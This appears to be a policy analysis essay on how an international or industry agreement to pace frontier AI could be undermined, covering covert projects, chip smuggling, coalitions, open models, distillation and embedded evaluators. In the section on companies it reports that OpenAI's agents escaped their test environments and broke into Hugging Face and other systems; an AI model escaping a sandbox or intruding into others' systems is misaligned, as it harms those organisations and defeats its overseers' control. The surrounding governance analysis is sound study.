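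Suppose the nearer rival gives the faster one its best model. The faster rival is then 5 months behind and still gains 0.75 months per month, so it uses up the remaining 2-month margin in 2.7 months. If the two also merge their chips, the time falls only to 2.5 months. By the square-root rule, the faster rival has nine times as many chips as the nearer one, so merging them raises the faster one's speed by just 5 percent.

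Nearly all of the danger in this example comes from transferring a file. Counting chips under an agreement would reveal no change in either country, yet the leader would have lost more than half of its time to respond. The result assumes that the recipient can use the model fully at once, though this may take some weeks in practice, and that the two rivals differ in speed only because of their chips.

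### A joint project outside the United States and China

Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition that would work in the open. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. In a memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, they argue for sharing the work because developing a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, while the cost of running AI grows with the number of users in each country.

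Those development costs are rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they caution that the method behind these figures has significant limitations. They compare these costs with more than €20 billion in European Union commitments, which include five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027.

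On the October 2025 figures, the other six G7 members together had about 7 percent as much computing power as the United States. By the square-root rule, a single project using all of it would work at 27 percent of the speed of an American project using every American chip. If the six had equal shares and worked alone, each would reach 11 percent. Pooling would therefore help them a great deal but still leave them well behind China's 46 percent. Abecassis and colleagues accept that matching American or Chinese investment is not feasible in the short term, but argue that it is unnecessary because companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

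Their estimate of talent is more favourable. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number is best treated as an upper limit on how many of them a coalition could recruit, since it includes people who emigrated to American laboratories and may not want to leave. Freedom Frequency notes that the United States attracts foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, with access to computing power as well as higher pay. A coalition might therefore have to build data centres before it could recruit researchers.

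Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, expects that most countries will never have frontier AI. That seems right for countries acting alone, and a leader may reasonably ignore most of them in its calculations, but assuming that they won't pool their work would be riskier. In the previous section, a rival 24 months behind took 84 months to use up the leader's margin. If a coalition of such states came within 8 months of the leader, one member that cheated with the coalition's model could use up that margin in 20 months, even if it closed the gap at the same rate as that rival.

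### If China pooled its companies' chips

A government can also pool resources within its own borders. CSIS argues that concentration matters more than totals, and raises the possibility that China might combine its companies' chips in one project while American companies remained divided. The national ratio of nine to one in America's favour would then overstate America's advantage. CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and might keep pace as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

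Parrack's figures show how much a merger could change. Suppose four equal Chinese companies hold all of China's chips, and a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as many as each of them. Each Chinese company then works at about half the laboratory's speed, and the American lead grows. If the four merge, they have slightly more chips than the laboratory and work about 7 percent faster than it does, so the lead begins to shrink.

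Parrack replies that the United States has computing power to spare. If China put half of its chips into research, each American frontier laboratory could match that with a small fraction of its own chips, and the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left for running AI as China would. That figure assumes that only one laboratory matches China's research. If four did so separately, the ratio would still be 14.

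The claim that a small fraction of the American laboratory's chips would be enough is weaker. In the four-company example, the laboratory would need 57 percent of its chips to match half of China's. If one Chinese company already held half of the country's chips, the laboratory would need 29 percent, but a merger would then speed up that company by only 1.4 times. A single American laboratory therefore needs a larger share of its chips to keep up when China has more to gain from pooling.

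The American advantage would be decisive if the United States could also pool its work. With nine times the chips in one project, it would work about three times as fast as a fully merged China. But combining rival companies takes time, and a leader that planned to combine them only after detecting a violation would have to include that time in its reserve.

### What holds coalitions back

Sharing a model or an algorithm gives a partner what it needs to become a competitor. Frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, and a secret cannot be taken back once a partner has learned it. The coalition's most advanced member has the most to lose from sharing, so it has the most reason to refuse the transfers that would most worry the leader. In a covert coalition, any member could also report the others to the leader in return for concessions.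 Open coalitions are less exposed to this risk but can be slow. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that long searches for consensus have hampered some earlier international projects, and recommend giving appointed managers the freedom to run the one they propose.

A covert merger also gives monitors more chances to discover the project, which can outweigh the time it saves. Suppose three rivals run separate projects, each with a 10 percent monthly chance of discovery, and each needs 20 months to use up the leader's margin. The chance that at least one finishes undiscovered is 32 percent. If they merge their chips, they need only 11.5 months, but monitors can now find the project through any of the three countries. If those chances of discovery are independent and one discovery exposes everyone, the merged project has about a 3 percent chance of finishing undiscovered.

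Passing on a model does not have this drawback. Working alone, the faster rival in the earlier example has a 50 percent chance of staying hidden until it uses up the leader's margin. With the nearer rival's model, its chance rises to about 76 percent, because it needs much less time and still has only one project to hide. These figures leave out the risk that spies notice the transfer.

Potential members may prefer to join the leader. The bridge powers depend on advanced chips sold largely by American companies, so the United States could limit how quickly their coalition grew, smuggling aside. It could also offer them a better deal. The Carnegie Endowment argues that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure, and favors a broader coalition that pools its land, power generation and capital.

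On the October 2025 figures, adding the chips of the other six G7 members to the American stock would raise American research speed by only about 4 percent, while adding them to China's stock would raise Chinese research speed by 16 percent. The United States would therefore gain more by keeping these countries out of a rival coalition than by using their chips itself. China would probably regard these countries as part of the American side, much as the Soviet Union regarded British and French nuclear forces in its arms talks with the United States.

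## Countries outside the agreement

A state that has not joined the agreement breaks no promise when it trains a model larger than the agreement allows, and inspectors have no right to visit it. It can affect the leader by catching up on its own, by passing chips, models or methods to a rival, or by hosting work that a member state may not do at home.

If a country outside the agreement catches up by itself, the leader has one more competitor, but its margin over its main rival stays the same. If the country instead helps or hosts a rival, that rival can cheat faster or in ways that are harder to find, so a margin that was safe against the rival alone may be too small.

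### Catching up without help

A non-party's own work matters only if it progresses faster than the agreement allows the leader to, and starts near enough to catch up while the agreement lasts. The country doesn't need to hide its work, so it can use every chip it owns. The leader will probably notice the country catching up, but must still persuade it to stop, or resume its own research, before losing the lead.

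The table below shows how long that would take in an invented case where the non-party's researchers and models are as good as the leader's. The calculation uses the 3-month reserve and the square-root rule from earlier sections.

| Non-party's chips, as a share of the leader's | Research speed, as a share of the leader's normal pace | Starts 8 months behind, leader stopped | Starts 8 months behind, leader at 10% of normal | Starts 24 months behind, leader stopped |
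|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 50 months | Never | 17.5 years |
| 2% | 14% | 35 months | 10 years | 12 years |
| 5% | 22% | 22 months | 40 months | 8 years |
| 10% | 32% | 16 months | 23 months | 5.5 years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few published estimates of how soon others would catch up if the leading countries paused. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Under a US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement, they think the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years". By the square-root rule, a state 8 months behind a leader that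 has stopped would need about 11 percent of the leader's chips to draw level in two years.

Few countries are likely to have that many. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all the countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together hold about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. Governments and companies have announced very large sites, including 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, but far more has been announced than built. One government-backed cloud operating in Abu Dhabi has just over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or perhaps 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had just under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so on average each had about a hundred times as many as that cloud.

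South Korea shows that a middle-sized country can train its own AI model with a small number of chips. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects kept by a Washington think tank, describes a model called A.X K1. A group led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, based on a common rule of thumb that multiplies the model's 33 billion active parameters by its 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text and then by six.

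Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training A.X K1 took about twice that many, but only about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A country outside the agreement could therefore routinely exceed a cautious treaty limit and still be far from the frontier.

A country outside the agreement is more of a threat to the party in second place than to the leader. If the second-place party is 8 months behind the leader and the outside country is 24 months behind, the outside country has to gain only 16 months to catch up with the second-place party, compared with 24 to catch up with the leader.

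### Chips that pass through third countries

Chips are the slowest thing to pass to a rival, but the best evidence of secret transfers is also about chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and roughly what xAI had at the time.

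The researchers estimated this quantity in two ways:

- For diversion, they listed the shipments that prosecutors or journalists say left the legitimate supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. The result was about 530,000.
- For resale, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips a typical seller handles in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. This gave about 700,000.

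Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The combined estimate is still close to the higher figure because both estimates have long upper tails. Much of the uncertainty is about what share of diverted chips is ever discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

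Companies in third countries played a large part. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the diversion list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that redirected them to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

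Trade records also point to Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

The pace of smuggling matters as much as the total for a leader setting its tolerance for cheating. Epoch AI estimates that about 480,000 H100-equivalents reached China in 2025, or 40,000 a month. At that pace, smugglers would need about a year to supply the hidden project in *AI 2040*, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents.

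The effect on China's research depends on where the chips go. Smuggling increased China's stock by about half, from roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.9 million. (Both totals are far above the 231,000 that Abecassis and colleagues gave for China in October 2025, probably because that count covered only known clusters.) By the square-root rule, the extra chips would speed up Chinese research by about a quarter (range 11 to 53 percent). If a covert project grew in proportion, the original rival's deadline would shrink from 20 months to 16.

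That loss is modest, but smuggled chips don't appear in the records that inspectors would use to count a country's stock, so a government could put all of them into a covert project and leave its declared data centres untouched. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's total. The hidden project in *AI 2040* has only 0.25 percent in 2029 and moves at about 7 percent of the speed of open research. With 3 percent, it would move at about 24 percent of that speed and could gain 5 months on a stopped leader in under two years, rather than six years.

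An agreement would probably make smuggling on this scale harder. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government has had no treaty obligation to stop it. Under an agreement, smugglers would have to get past inspectors in China as well as customs officers abroad, and both powers could track new chips from the factory. The estimate covers smuggling that only one government opposed, so it is weaker evidence of how much smugglers could move if both did.

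Even so, investigators tend to discover smuggling late, when the chips may already have been running for a year. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

### Open models and copied answers

A non-party can pass on a model without meaning to help anyone in particular. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own chips (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

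Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier vary with the test:

- **General ability.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's own index gave an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.
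- **Hacking and cyber defence.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found four to seven months for a model released in June.
- **Private tests.** *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on those whose questions are secret.

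The longer gap on secret questions suggests that some developers tune their models to the published tests, so three months is probably an underestimate. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the overall gap with the best public models, and the gap with the best unreleased ones is longer.

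Open models limit how far behind any country can be in the AI it uses. If the distant rival in the earlier hypothetical example downloaded a model 6 months behind the frontier and could develop it as well as its makers could, it would use up the leader's margin in 12 months instead of 84.

A model's weights do not include the training data or the experience needed to build its successor, and most governments do not try to build one. They adapt an open model to local languages and needs at a fraction of the cost, according to CNAS, and Meta's Llama is the most common starting point. Running a model also takes computing power, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

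A state can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a method often called distillation. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that this reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a state with a tenth of the leader's computing power could train as though it had 40 percent. Distillation does not require much text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller ones, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

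Copying helps a follower approach the model it copies, but overtaking that model takes new research. Very small copies are also much less capable than the original. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a difficult science test, while its smallest copy scored 33.8 percent. The leader can also refuse to sell access to its best model, and followers then can't copy it unless somebody steals it.

Methods are harder to withhold. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. *AI 2040* envisages public research, so new algorithms would reach non-parties as soon as they reached the parties. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion wanted strict secrecy instead. The reply was that the American and Chinese governments could probably run larger and better-informed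 covert projects than any outsider, so restricting algorithms to those two governments might be no safer than publishing them.

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the best open models, so the spread of capable models would slow sharply if both countries stopped them from releasing stronger ones. Models already published would stay in circulation. The leader should therefore measure its lead over a country outside the agreement from the best model that country can download, then add the time that country would need to acquire the skills and chips it lacks.

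### Work done abroad for a party

A rival could also move forbidden research to a country where inspectors cannot follow, as Germany did with secret military work in the Soviet Union after the First World War. This would succeed only if the host had or could get suitable chips, the rival could send researchers or connect remotely, and both kept the work secret.

Chinese customers can already rent computing power in data centres outside China, generally without breaching American export controls. Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China excludes rented computing, so any that Chinese developers use is additional. There is little evidence on how much they rent.

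Renting chips that are already running could take days or weeks. Building new data centres takes much longer. The Carnegie Endowment finds that major projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and slowest in Germany.

Some research would need very few chips. In a discussion of covert projects, MIRI cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. A rival could develop ideas in a rented office abroad and take them home. But many ideas still have to be tested in large training runs, which monitors can notice more easily.

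The main danger of hosting is that it delays discovery. In the original case, a covert project had a 12 percent chance of staying hidden long enough to use up the margin. Suppose that moving it abroad cut the monthly chance of discovery from 10 to 5 percent, because only intelligence agencies could look for it. Its chance of staying hidden long enough would rise to 36 percent. If the host also doubled the project's chips, the project would need 14 months instead of 20, and its chance of staying hidden that long would be almost half.

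Moving a project abroad could make cheating easier to detect, since officials and technicians in the host country might also talk. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its present rate. If so few people matter so much, monitors could learn a good deal by tracking where they are. This would work less well once AI systems did most of the research, because a model could be run abroad while its developers stayed at home.

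### Whether other countries have to join

MIRI argues that even a harmless non-party is a burden, because somebody has to check that it is harmless. This burden falls most heavily on the first members, which have many outsiders to watch and few states to share the work. Small countries with little intelligence capacity may then hesitate to join. Researchers may also move to non-parties, and companies there can undercut competitors that pay for compliance, which gives those competitors a reason to lobby against the agreement.

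MIRI proposes using benefits and pressure to get outside countries to join. Members would get supervised access to shared computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could refuse to import their AI services. Members' citizens and companies would be barred from funding, staffing or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Former AI developers would be offered paid work in safer fields. If a project approached superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or destroying hardware.

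These remedies suit some dangers better than others. Chip controls would work best against a country trying to catch up by itself, because American, Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch companies dominate the main stages of production. MIRI thinks a rogue state short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the members' advantage. Its draft treaty gives a shorter estimate of a couple of years, but for an agreement without global enforcement, so chip controls may account for much of the difference. The ban on assistance is aimed at work done abroad, but it would be hard to enforce against a government that secretly sponsored the work, and none of the remedies can recall a published model.

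Astral Codex Ten's essay on Plan A, the strategy that *AI 2040* describes, takes a more relaxed view of countries outside the agreement. They would eventually follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Their membership "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI, but including them would be a good gesture. The essay's author presents this as a personal opinion, so it may not reflect the AI Futures Project's position.

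Current evidence supports this view of what other countries can build. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. CNAS reports that the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and finds it hard to imagine any government computing project outside China being independent of American technology in the near term. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the bridge powers together could probably assemble enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment.

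The same evidence is much less informative about helping a rival. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has a frontier developer, yet companies operating there are central to one of the largest alleged smuggling cases. A country with data centres to rent can also host a rival without having a frontier developer of its own. MIRI has the better argument about these countries.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Plan A depends on third countries even if they never sign. It requires the United States and China to control every important chip factory, including Taiwan's, and the essay assumes they can because the countries with the factories are client states on "very short leashes". MIRI likewise expects the two powers to lead and most others to follow. The leader needs a third country to cooperate on records of chip sales, inspections of large data centres, and checks on who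 rents them. Formal membership is one way to get that cooperation, and a trade agreement might be another.

A leader that wanted to protect its margin over China would therefore start with the countries that make chips, trade them or rent them out. It could leave most others until later, but not indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten warns that training a dangerous model may eventually take no more hardware than a university has, at which point "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers".

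## Companies as competitors

Governments would sign an agreement to limit AI, but companies build almost all of the most capable systems. A company's closest rival is often in its own country. An agreement that leaves the United States safely ahead of China may therefore still expose an American company to more cheating than it can tolerate.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei knows more than outsiders do but has an interest in describing the race as close. His figure for China roughly fits outside estimates of the national lead, which is some reason to trust his estimate for companies.

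Release dates are a poor substitute for such estimates, because a company may hold back its best model. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. A competitor that judged OpenAI only by its public models would have underestimated how advanced OpenAI was.

### How companies differ from states

A company that falls behind can lose customers and investors long before anyone's security is at stake. Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been preparing to do the same but decided to wait while it continued its safety work.

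Companies also have few ways to punish a cheat. A government can impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or prosecute. A company that catches a competitor breaking a shared limit can publicise the violation, complain to a regulator or stop observing the limit too. None of these takes away the competitor's gains, and the last one ends the restraint the limit was meant to secure. Competition law also restricts what companies may promise each other.

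Cheating is also easier for a company than for a state. A state that breaks a treaty has to hide chips from foreign inspectors, whereas a company can often use its known chips and misreport what it uses them for. Larsen and Dean propose a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, which would cut research speed to about 48 percent of normal. If all the leading companies had to follow the cap, one that secretly ignored it would gain about half a month of lead for every month it went undetected.

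### Why a company tolerates less than its government

The table below applies the two-party condition to companies and to the US government. The leads are based on Amodei's two estimates, with "a few months" read as up to three months. The companies' closing rate comes from the example above. The reserves and the government's closing rate are invented.

| Leader and rival | Lead (months) | Reserve (months) | Closing rate | Longest tolerable time undetected (months) |
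|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, rival 1 month behind | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company, rival 2 months behind | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Company, rival 3 months behind | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| US government, China 6 months behind | 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 12 |
| US government, China 12 months behind | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 36 |

A one-month reserve is generous to the companies because it assumes they can confirm a violation and restart their own research within weeks. If they needed three months, as the government does, none of them would have any margin.

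The government also loses less than the company does when a domestic competitor cheats. If the second American company secretly overtook the first, the United States would be at least as far ahead of China as before. The government would still have reason to object, because the limits are meant to prevent dangerous AI as well as preserve a ranking. But the government could take a year to find the violation without losing its lead over China, and by then the company that followed the rules would have been in second place for months.

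This difference matters for an international agreement because companies can pressure their governments. A company that suspects its nearest competitor of cheating may ask for looser limits long before its government sees any danger from abroad.

A company can limit its losses by making its restraint temporary. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes the research if the others do not follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Irving is answering critics who treat a unilateral pause as leaving the race permanently.

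Companies could instead promise to stop if their competitors do. Irving doubts that such promises would be easier to get, because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies tend not to do. Irving's own plan has the same problem later, when the company has to decide whether the others have really followed. With a margin of a month or two, it could not wait long for clearer evidence.

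### When one company breaks a government's promise

A government that joins an agreement answers for every company in its territory. If a country has four frontier companies, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of staying within the limits in a given year, the chance that all four do so is 81 percent. A violation by just one company looks to the other parties like a breach by the country.

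A company acting alone is still less dangerous than a government-ordered project. It has only its own chips, and it has to hide from its own government as well as from foreign monitors. In the original case, a covert project had a 12 percent chance of staying hidden for the 20 months it needed. If domestic regulators also had an independent 10 percent chance of finding it each month, its chance of staying hidden would fall to about 1.5 percent. Regulators who found the project could order the company to stop, so a foreign competitor that was ahead would need to keep less of its lead in reserve.

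When a government orders the violation, this protection disappears. Regulators ignore it, intelligence services help conceal it, and the project may use several companies' chips. Foreign monitors might find the same evidence, such as undeclared training in a private data centre, whether the company acted alone or on government orders, and a government that had ordered the work could blame the company. A leader that cannot tell whether the government was involved has to plan as if it was.

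A company can also cause an international incident that nobody ordered. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Parrack lists further intrusions, including a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia, and notes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Australia is an American ally, but a rival government that found American AI agents in its systems might not believe that they had acted without orders.

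### Evaluators inside companies

The most direct way to shorten the time a company can cheat undetected is to put monitors inside it. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. The precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.

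Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November.

Even good evaluators would struggle to catch a company's violation in time. With a 50 percent chance of finding a violation each month, five times the chance assumed for a foreign covert project, they would still miss a quarter of violations over two months. Outside monitors with a 10 percent monthly chance would miss 81 percent.

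Evaluators may do more good by limiting how much a company can hide. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to capabilities research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on research depends on such checks, even one that does not mention computing power, because a company can always break the limit by using chips that nobody effectively monitors.

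In their supplements to the 15 percent cap, Larsen and Dean concede that a determined company could defeat their basic auditing method, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a cheating company could devote 21 percent to capabilities research instead of 15. By the square-root rule, it would work at 57 percent of normal speed while its honest competitor worked at 48 percent, gaining only 0.09 months of lead per month. A competitor that was two months ahead, with one month in reserve, could go 11 months without detecting the violation instead of two. The 6 percent is a design target for a system that does not yet exist, but the gain is large enough that even a much worse result would help.

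Other limits need different evidence. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies wait before using a new model in their own work. To show auditors when the wait began, a company would send them a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. A hash would stop the company from backdating a model it had registered, but would not reveal one that it had never registered.

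A government could impose such limits by law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) think the US government could already do this with little preparation. Their options include a temporary halt to improving frontier models and a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A third option would require companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent, so auditors would not have to judge whether the work was really about safety. Publication would expose serious cheating and give competitors any advance the work contained.

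### What the 2026 proposals would slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing committed nobody to using those tools, so the letter is better evidence that people in competing companies see the same problem than that their employers would accept a limit.

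Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as the parties could verify compliance.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

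Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect. The two judgements are compatible. If the next model comes out six weeks late, Anthropic loses half of a three-month lead, and customers may notice. But its researchers can keep working in the meantime, so most of the progress towards dangerous capabilities continues.

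Outsiders have little way of knowing how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could answer the question by checking the company's training plans.

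*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence. It uses the AI Futures Project's latest model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
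| 14-day wait before using new models for research | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones | 126 days to superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has little effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The loss still adds up because each model helps build the next, so a 60-day wait can cause a delay twice as long. Lifland's figures also assume, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If companies could exempt small improvements, they could keep upgrading their researchers' models, and the delay would shrink.

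Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They raised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. On that forecast, even the longest delay in the table would move the milestones by only part of a year, less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September.

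These estimates seem to describe a leading company that obeys the rule. Lifland's example of the 60-to-90-day wait has one American developer, labelled "Leading lab". Anthropic alone decided on the six-week delay, while Gould and Bostock take a wait that Amodei proposed for AI companies generally and apply it to that model. The first dangerous system anywhere would be delayed as long as the model predicts only if every close competitor slowed down too. If one company waits alone, the delay is at most that company's lead over its nearest competitor.

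Suppose a company that is two months ahead adopts a wait on its own. On Gould and Bostock's figures, the 14-day version would delay it by 37 days, and it would still reach superintelligence about three weeks before its competitor. The 60-day version would delay it by a little over four months, so a competitor that refused to wait would get there about two months before it. Superintelligence would then arrive only two months later than if no one had waited. This may be why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily but wants a law to require 60 to 90 days.

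In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the voluntary offer hopelessly small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the second essay, he raised the slower speed to 85. This is a fair judgement of how much safety 14 days can add, but a company that waited much longer on its own would mostly just lose its place to a competitor.

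### Capture, competition law and the national lead

Critics sometimes accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei acknowledges the charge in his September essay. A common speed limit would favor whichever company was ahead when it took effect, and audits would cost a new entrant proportionally more than an established company.

Amodei replies that he wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed, and that he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a mostly critical commentary. These positions make it less likely that Anthropic is seeking protection from stricter rules or lawsuits, but they do not help new entrants. Annawang's proposal would help some of them by exempting models below a fixed level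 of capability, though a newcomer near the frontier would still bear the full cost.

Amodei also believes that companies can improve each other's behaviour without an agreement. Job candidates who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators is at least consistent with this. Mowshowitz objects that a company that tries to set an example while leading also encourages the others to race. Setting an example seems to work best for practices that barely slow development, because a company that copies a long waiting period gives up part of its lead.

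Competition law is a more immediate obstacle to stronger coordination, because competitors that agree to delay or withhold products may be breaking the law even if their motive is safety. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They can both be right, because a company can slow its own development or admit evaluators without asking anyone, while a shared limit on the pace of development requires an agreement or a law.

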